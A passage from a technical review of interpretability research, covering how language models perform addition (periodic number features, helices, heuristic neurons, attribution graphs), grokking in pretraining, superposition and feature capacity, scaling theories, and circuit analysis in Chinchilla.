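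Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten numbers. Together they can identify the last digit, but they can't distinguish 95 from 85 or 105. Longer waves, which favour a broad range of numbers around the answer, supply its rough size. When Zhou and colleagues removed each kind of wave from the model's components, accuracy fell from 99.7% to these levels:

| Waves removed | From MLP blocks | From attention | From both |
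|---|---|---|---|
| Long (rough size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short (last digit) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors fitted this explanation. Without long waves in the MLP blocks, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it was usually wrong by less than 6. The MLP blocks also help to find the last digit. Removing their short waves lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on its own, but by 51 points when the short waves in attention had already been removed.

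The short waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on the addition questions alone, starting from random weights, it developed no such waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and many of its wrong answers were off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54.0% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it started with a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. The small grokked networks, by contrast, learn their circles from the addition task itself. One possible reason for the difference is that a network can approximate an ordinary sum from the sizes of the numbers alone, which does not help in modular addition.

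Zhou and colleagues found waves with similar periods in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that they prompted with worked examples instead of fine-tuning. For GPT-4 they could examine only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence, because a model that used the school method and made a mistake in the tens column would also be off by a multiple of 10.

### Adding by rotation

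Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a full algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They modelled the vector at a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the language model. The list has nine entries, namely the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. Each cosine and sine place the number on a circle, and the first entry stretches the circles out along a line, which makes a helix.

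To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | A last digit of 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. The two numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and opposite each other on the one with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the smaller circles protect against such errors. In a preliminary test, they added numbers using the straight line that best fitted GPT-J's representations. The line fitted almost perfectly, but for sums below 100 this method gave the right answer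 less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

They tested the helix with activation patching, giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing the vector at that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, or 86% of the 8.34 increase from the real vector. A nine-number summary that captured as much of the vectors' variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the nine-number summary on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model probably represents other aspects of numbers too.

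In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the final position. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these waves preserved about 75% of the accuracy that these neurons supported. That is good for a model with 6 billion parameters, but well below the result for the small modular-addition network, where a similar replacement did not reduce accuracy.

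Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the main gap in the evidence. They call the algorithm the clock and suspect that the MLP blocks use the usual trigonometric identities for this step. A helix for a + b doesn't establish that the model uses the clock, because pizza networks also produce waves in a + b. The helix for a + b was less important in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLP blocks have a different design.

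The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, where waves with a period of 10 also raise the logits of the numbers 10 above and below the answer. A failure to carry is a less likely cause, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common than other errors when the last digits added up to more than 10.

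### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They argue instead that the models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it.

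For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Given "226 − 68 =", it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, but also those of many wrong answers. Other neurons respond to different properties of the same prompt, such as the first number being even. The right answer gets the highest logit because it fits more of the patterns than any other number.

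Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons per layer in the later MLP blocks of Llama 3 8B were enough to keep faithfulness high. They listed patterns, or heuristics, and found that 91% of these neurons fitted at least one. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. In models of every size tested, disabling the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular prompt did more damage than disabling the same number of other heuristic neurons.

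These results show that the neurons matter, but they don't rule out an algorithm. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2, so Kantamneni and Tegmark could count it as part of their helix, while Nikankin and colleagues count it as a rule. Both studies examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of their disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism, but only one part. They also acknowledge that people chose the patterns on their list, which may differ from the categories the model uses.

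The main difference is whether one formula can predict how the neurons work together. For addition in GPT-J, a formula captures most of the behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues' case against a single formula is stronger for Llama and for the other operations. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so even a complete account of addition would leave much of the model's arithmetic unexplained.

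### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace addition in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced these graphs as a way to follow a computation through a more interpretable copy of the model. For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths.

One path estimates the answer's size. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for the pair of last digits 6 and 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

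This method needs no separate carrying step, because the rough estimate is already based on both full numbers. But the estimate has to be within 5 of the answer. If it had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph shows a different method.

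The researchers call the feature for the digits 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature because the model appears to have memorised the sums of single digits. This may be more compatible with addition by rotation than it seems, because the method divides the model's activity into separate features, so a rotation on a circle with ten positions could appear in the graph as a set of memorised pairs. The model splits addition into parts much as GPT-2 XL does, where long waves give the rough size and short waves give the last digit.

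The same lookup-table feature is active in text that contains no written sum. For example, the journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Claude predicts the year in a citation of that volume, the feature for 6 and 9 contributes to the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs addition and doesn't just recognise the format of an arithmetic problem.

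### Adding six months to August

Calendar questions offer a more direct comparison with the small networks, because months wrap around after December. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. The model does arrange the months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle to add modulo 12.

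The mechanism depends on 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18, about 0.2% of the block's neurons. They form separate groups, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the work, describes each group as solving a small modular sum. For 6 + 8, one group computes that the answer is even, another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and another that it ends in 4.

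This makes addition in Llama look more like one algorithm than Nikankin and colleagues' results suggested. But the causal evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers had to amplify the circles to many times their natural size to change the month that Llama named. Goodfire therefore calls the account incomplete.

Periodic representations of numbers therefore recur across model sizes and families. Someone who knew only the small networks could have predicted these representations and the separate calculation for each period. But they would have got the periods wrong, as well as the algorithm for adding calendar months, and they could not have predicted which components compute the sum. In GPT-2 XL, short-period waves appear mainly in the attention layers' outputs, while in GPT-J and Llama, MLP blocks compute the sum. This difference may partly reflect how it was measured, because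 some late attention heads in GPT-J pass on results that earlier MLP blocks computed.

### Why one pass over the data makes grokking unlikely

Nanda and colleagues' network grokked after thousands of passes over the same examples, but developers usually train a language model on each passage about once. Almost every batch is new to the model, so its training loss measures how well it predicts unseen text. A long gap between memorising and generalising can therefore occur only on text that is repeated during training.

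Pythia-6.9B shows no sign of such a transition as it learns arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints from step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The neurons in the final mechanism took on their roles gradually. On average, neurons that kept their roles to the end provided 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance at each earlier checkpoint. Disabling the neurons whose patterns fitted a prompt destroyed accuracy at every checkpoint, so the model had no separate memorising mechanism that could replace them. An abrupt change before step 23,000 remains possible, because Pythia had already trained on about 48 billion tokens by then.

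### Local grokking in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) reported in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that a form of grokking occurs in pretraining. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, the 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Xu used to study induction heads. To apply the idea of grokking to a language model, they had to redefine both memorising and generalising.

The researchers counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on questions about mathematics, coding, common sense and chemistry. They grouped the passages by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them reliably. Then they matched groups of passages with groups of questions that had similar text.

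In four matched pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this *local* grokking because it happens at different times for different groups, whereas a small network typically generalises to nearly all unseen examples together.

The study's design weakens this evidence. Each group contains the questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same checkpoint, so the model's accuracy on that group will jump around that point even if its accuracy on the whole benchmark rises smoothly. The delay is less a product of the design, but it is measured between two different tasks. Predicting a web page about mathematics is easier than solving a mathematics problem, so a model could learn to predict the page sooner without memorising anything.

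Li and colleagues' definition can count a passage as memorised before the model has trained on it, if the model has learned to predict similar text. They acknowledge this, and say that earlier studies might have called it generalisation. The definition also doesn't require the model to fail on unseen examples of the same task, as small networks do before they grok.

Their second finding concerns what happens inside the model after the loss levels off. In each layer of OLMoE, a router chooses which experts, or blocks of MLP parameters, will process a token. Li and colleagues listed the main experts for each passage, layer by layer, and called the list its pathway. They then defined two measures:

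- *Pathway distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's pathway into another's. If two passages use the same experts except for one in the third layer, the distance is 1.
- *Pathway consistency* is how similar a passage's chosen experts are from one layer to the next, judged by the vectors that the router uses to choose them.

After the model had memorised a group of passages, the pathways they took through its experts grew more alike and more consistent. This change was greatest in the early layers, while in the last layer the pathways became less alike. The distances between mathematics and coding pathways showed no steady trend, which suggests that the model was developing shared processing for related text and not simply using fewer experts overall.

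Li and colleagues propose these measures as a cheap way to monitor generalisation, because both need only training data. They correlated them with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Measure | Mathematics | Coding | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
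| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

(The paper's formula for consistency gives *higher* values to less consistent pathways, so the positive correlations presumably use the reverse.)

The correlations are high, but each comes from at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Over such a period, any quantity that changes steadily will correlate strongly with accuracy. The evidence would be more convincing if the measures predicted which of several training runs would generalise best, or detected a run whose accuracy had stopped improving. Li and colleagues also proved a result linking simpler routing to better generalisation, but it applies to a one-layer model with a fixed router, while their experiments concern how routing changes during training.

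Li and colleagues saw the pattern recur at a very different size, in a 55-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on about 25 billion tokens. Its pathways also grew more alike and more consistent after memorisation, which supports the claim that such models keep reorganising after their loss levels off. This reorganisation resembles the hidden circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' network. But Li and colleagues did not identify a memorising circuit or a general one that replaced it, so their evidence is not enough to call the change grokking.

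### Grokking and two-step questions

Grokking in the classic sense has also been produced on a task closer to ordinary language use, which is combining two learned facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 might be asked when Barack's wife was born. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts of this kind. The models learned to combine the facts only after training far past the point where they had fitted the training data.

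Standard transformers have particular difficulty using one fact to look up another. They tend to look up facts in their early layers, so "Michelle" becomes available only partway through the model. The later layers would then have to look up Michelle's birth year, but training on single facts has stored it in the early layers. A model that shares parameters between layers avoids this problem because its later layers can look up the same facts as its earlier ones.

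He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether grokking improves such a model. Their training data contained 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The researchers then tested the model on two-step questions that used those held-out facts. They also decoded the vectors in its middle layers to see whether these vectors represented the linking entity, such as Michelle.

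The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right linking entity began to appear consistently in the middle layers for the held-out questions. The model took longer to learn to turn that entity into the right answer, and its accuracy stabilised only after 1 million steps. As in modular addition, part of the mechanism was in place long before the answers were right.

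He and colleagues then trained another model with extra two-step questions that paired each held-out fact with a familiar one, with the held-out fact first in some questions and second in others. Within 300,000 steps, whenever the model answered a held-out question correctly, the right linking entity appeared in its middle layers. It also handled new facts as well as the grokked model did. The familiar facts had used the same path from early in training, so they conclude that grokking gradually connects more facts to an existing path rather than creating a new way of reasoning, which would make long training mainly a substitute for missing examples.

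When the extra questions used the held-out facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the right linking entity no longer appeared in the middle layers. A researcher looking only at the accuracy curve would have inferred that the usual circuit had formed, so a late jump in accuracy is poor evidence for any particular mechanism.

He and colleagues tested transfer by fine-tuning the models on 2,000 new facts. If a question used a new fact in its first step, the grokked model could often answer it straight away. If the question used the new fact in its second step, the model still found the linking entity but could not complete the answer without much longer training or more examples. The model with the misleading accuracy curve memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

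The evidence for the shared path comes from decoding the linking entity, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A stronger test would be to remove that information and check whether the answer changes. He and colleagues also studied only models with shared parameters, and they caution that their results may not extend to standard transformers, which appear unable to generalise in this way even after very long training.

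## How capacity is divided among features as models widen

The circuits described so far use vectors to pass along information such as whether a subject is plural or which name has appeared twice. Larger models usually have longer vectors, which have room for more of this information. A feature with its own dimension in a wide model might share one with other features in a narrow model, or be missing from it. A theory of which features change in this way comes from experiments on very small networks and mathematical analysis of them.

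### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a property of the input that a network represents by a direction in its vectors. If "plural" has the direction W_1 and "written in French" has the direction W_2, the vector is

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …,

where x_i is how strongly feature i is present. A later component can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. When all the directions are at right angles, this picks out one feature and ignores the rest. But a vector of m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

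To find out when superposition is worthwhile, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of n feature values into m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually absent (x_i = 0), and its importance determines how much the loss counts errors in reconstructing it.

In the simplest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so h = x_1 − x_2. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, then h = 0.8. The network computes 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the second, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are right. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, then h = 0.2, and the network outputs 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong.

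Sharing a dimension therefore reduces error when the two features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the trade-off for features that are either on or off. If each is on with probability p, sharing gives an expected error of 2p², while storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives p. For p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05.

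The same example shows how a researcher could wrongly conclude that a narrow model lacks a feature. A linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can recover only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while the network with ReLU recovers about 95% of that variation at p = 0.05.

### Measuring a feature's share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

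C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

A feature's capacity is the squared overlap of its direction with itself, divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. Shi and colleagues show that this equals what Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. It differs from a network's information capacity.

Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. Each direction's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is cos 120° = −½. Each feature's capacity is therefore

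1² / (1² + (−½)² + (−½)²) = 1 / 1.5 = 2/3.

If the network instead represents two features at right angles and ignores the third, the first two each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0 + 0) = 1. The third has no direction, so the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set its capacity to 0.

| Arrangement in two dimensions | Features represented | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle | 2 | 1 | 2 |
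| Triangle | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |

The features' capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw several ways of dividing that capacity when they trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

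### Which features get capacity

A network's total capacity is limited, so giving one feature more leaves less for the others. Scherlis and colleagues work out the best division from each feature's marginal benefit, −∂L/∂C_i, which is how much the loss L falls per unit of capacity added to feature i.

Suppose features A and B both have part of a dimension, and the marginal benefit is 5 for A and 3 for B. Moving 0.01 of capacity from B to A lowers the loss by about 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the original division was not the best one. At the best division, all the features with part of a dimension must have the same marginal benefit, λ. This leaves three possibilities:

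- The network ignores a feature if even the first bit of capacity would be worth no more than λ.
- It gives the feature a full dimension if even the last bit is worth at least λ.
- Otherwise, the feature gets capacity until its marginal benefit falls to λ.

Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra amount of capacity helped a feature more than the last, moving capacity from one feature to another would keep improving the model until the first had none or the second had a full dimension.

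Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. When returns diminish, the best capacity for a feature of importance v_i is

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) × (v_i/t) − 2/(k − 3),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The number t is whatever makes the capacities add up to the width of the network. The number k, the kurtosis, is higher for sparser features. In a simple case, k = 1.8/p, where p is how often a feature is present. If p is 0.6 or more, k is at most 3, returns no longer diminish, and every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

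### The same feature at different widths

If features are present 36% of the time, k is 5 and the formula becomes C_i = 2v_i/t − 1. This table uses it to show how width affects the capacity given to five invented features, with importances from 10 down to 3.

| Width | Importance 10 | Importance 8 | Importance 6 | Importance 4 | Importance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
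| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The feature with importance 6 is absent at width 1, shares dimensions at widths 2 and 3, and has its own dimension at width 4, although the feature and the task stay the same. A researcher who studied only the narrowest network would not know it existed. At width 2, removing its direction would also disturb the feature with importance 8.

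Sparsity, meaning how rarely features are present, affects the division of capacity as much as width does. At width 2, if the features were present at least 60% of the time, only the top two would get any capacity. If they were present about 9% of the time, all five would share the two dimensions, with capacities from 0.71 down to 0.14.

Scherlis and colleagues summarise these effects in a phase diagram plotting one feature's capacity against its sparsity and its importance relative to the other features. As importance increases, a common feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1, while a sparse feature's capacity rises gradually through a region where it shares dimensions with other features. Trained networks with other kinds of neuron gave diagrams of the same general shape. The design used by Elhage and colleagues differs in that its features often stay at a capacity of about ½ over a wide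 range of conditions, because opposite pairs of features work so well in it.

Widening a model can increase the number of features it learns without giving each one more room. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and far fewer dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, so the average number of dimensions per learned feature stayed the same. Language probably contains a huge number of rare features, so a wider language model might also use much of its extra width for new features instead of separating the old ones.

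### Where language models differ from the toy networks

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks. One reason is that features in their basic toy model occur independently, while features of language often occur together. When they made pairs of features occur together, the network tended to put the pair at right angles. If there was no room, it placed them side by side, and with still less room it merged them into one direction. A narrow language model might therefore have a single feature where a wider one has two.

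The theory also assumes that each feature has one direction. This assumption fails when language models represent numbers and months as points on circles, since a circle takes up at least two dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite other quantities that vary along curves.

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues only stores features and reads them back, while a language model has to compute new features from old ones in each layer. Computing features can require far more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a family of logical tasks in which the number of dimensions needed to store the results grows only logarithmically with the number of results. However, the number of results that a network of width m can compute is at most roughly proportional to m²/log m.

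A feature's importance is a fixed number in the toy networks, but in a language model it depends on what later layers can do with the feature. A feature might therefore be worth representing in a deeper model but not in a shallower one of the same width.

Scherlis and colleagues' rule describes the best division of capacity, but training may not find it. Elhage and colleagues, for example, had to train each network several times and keep the best run to get clean results in two dimensions.

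Evidence from real language models is mixed, as these differences would suggest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for neurons that respond to particular features in models of different sizes. It reports that as models grew, some features gained their own neurons and others split into finer ones, but many stayed the same or appeared somewhat at random. The gains and splits fit the theory. However, counting neurons is only a rough test of it, because a neuron can respond to two features even if their directions are at right angles, as long as neither direction lines up with the neuron.

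### How loss falls with width

If superposition limits how well a model represents features, it should also affect how much the model improves as it widens. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of Elhage and colleagues' network. They gave features different frequencies and adjusted weight decay to vary the amount of superposition.

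With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and the loss comes from the rest. The rate at which the loss falls with width m depends on the feature frequencies. If the feature ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(a−1).

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

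(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Doubling the width roughly halves the interference, so the loss should fall as 1/m. In the experiments it did, unless a few features were far more common than the rest.

Liu, Liu and Gore compared this prediction with OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, which have from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps in the output layer, where each token has its own direction. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss as

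loss = c/m^s + a part that does not depend on size,

and found s = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore leaves about 53% of the first part, where the theory predicts 50%. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

The close match doesn't establish that superposition causes the improvement. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, and Liu, Liu and Gore say they don't know how much of the loss depends on depth. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. Their measurements also cover only tokens in the output layer, which are a small part of what a model represents.

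If strong superposition is also typical inside language models, a narrow model could already represent most of the features found in a wider one, but with more interference. Findings would then be more likely to transfer across model sizes, although the features would be harder to isolate in the narrow model.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same improvement by supposing that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, such as a fact or an algorithm, each of which the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the quantum ranked k is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

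If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model has room for is proportional to its parameter count, N. The skills it has not learned then contribute a loss proportional to 1/N^α. Each skill is learned abruptly, but overall loss falls smoothly as models grow because it averages over a huge number of skills.

Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In this account, model size doesn't affect that time, only how many skills a model can learn, starting with the most frequent. This would explain why common circuits form at the same time in models of every size while rarer ones appear only in large models.

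Suppose a small model has room for 1,000 skills and a large one for 10,000, and α is 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia. If both models learn skill 10 after 100 steps, the large model learns skill 5,000 after about

100 × (5,000/10)^1.083 ≈ 84,000 steps.

The small model never learns it, no matter how long it trains. Induction heads could be like skill 10, since repeated text is common and the heads form at about the same point in training in Pythia models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

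Experiments that altered the training text only partly support the link to frequency. Removing influential samples, which were often repetitive, delayed induction heads, but adding repetition did not significantly change when the heads began to form.

### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, and larger networks learned more tasks. The average loss nevertheless fell smoothly. This shows that the explanation can work when the data have this structure, which natural language may lack.

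In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens takes several skills. They accept that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation and that, with only one training run per size, some sharp drops could be noise.

They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the parameters of the smallest Pythia model, in the hope that each group would correspond to a skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with −1.08 predicted from α. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a weak test. Using Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.35 instead gives a prediction of −1.35, which is also within the margin of error.

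Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, provide better evidence that learning happens in steps. They trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each and tracked how the loss on individual tokens changed with model size. The loss on a typical token fit an S-shaped curve with a single drop well. These drops occurred at different model sizes for different tokens, which was enough to reproduce the smooth improvement in average loss. The same was true over the course of training. The curve captures only the largest drop for each token, so these results don't establish that each drop corresponds to one skill or circuit.

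In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the order in which models learn 91 simple tasks. They recorded when each of ten models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The models learned copying early and multi-step arithmetic late. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, although the times varied.

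The order varied with model size. OLMo-2 1B's order agreed more closely with that of Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size from another family (0.92), than with OLMo-2 13B's (0.72). This may be partly because the researchers counted tasks a model never learned as tied for last, and smaller models probably have more of these. Agreement also fell substantially when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's own best score. Their checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to compare the timing of circuits that form in the first few billion.

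Frequency probably isn't the only thing that determines the order in which skills are learned, because some skills depend on others. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combined two simpler ones was learned no earlier than either of them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their quantization model treats skills as independent and doesn't account for larger networks learning more efficiently in practice. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. Rare skills may therefore take less extra time to learn than the 1/frequency rule implies.

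More parameters also can't make up for missing examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to training on limited text and concludes that parameters and unique data jointly limit how many skills a model learns.

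## Circuit analysis in Chinchilla and Claude

If models learn common skills first and have room for rarer ones only as they grow, some circuits won't exist in any model small enough to study easily. Researchers who want to understand those circuits have to study large models directly. They have tried this with the largest version of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and with several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

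### A skill that smaller models lack

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt listed four answers, labelled A to D, and ended where the next token should be a letter. The model therefore had to work out which answer was right and find its letter.

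Three sizes of Chinchilla had the following accuracies. "Letter" scores a model by the answer letter it ranks highest, and "text" by the answer wording it ranks highest. Guessing would give 25%.

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matched a given word. Only the largest model did better than picking one of the four letters at random. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, which would fit the idea that models learn the most common skills first.

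### Finding 45 components out of 5,200

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, which makes 5,200 components. Patching them one at a time would take thousands of runs per prompt. Lieberum and colleagues instead began with each component's direct effect on the right letter:

net effect = (amount added to the right letter's logit) − (average amount added to the logits of A, B, C and D).

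If the right answer is B and a head adds 2.0 to the logit of B and 0.4 to each of the other three, the average is 0.8 and the net effect is 1.2. Because the logits come from a sum of all the components' outputs, a single run gives the net effect of every component.

Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, averaged over 128 prompts. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into a run on another, they recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's question. The standard techniques had worked on a model hundreds of times as large as GPT-2 small.

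But the whole circuit has more than 45 components, because the copied outputs already reflected the right answer, which earlier parts of the model had worked out. Lieberum and colleagues focused on the last stage and did not study how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge it needs.

The 32 heads fall into four rough groups by what they attend to from the final token. Correct-letter heads attend to the right label, and uniform heads attend to all four labels. Single-letter heads attend mostly to one label, such as A, whatever the answer is. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there. Most single-letter heads can't find the right answer on their own, so Chinchilla's good performance comes from a mixture of general and less general components.

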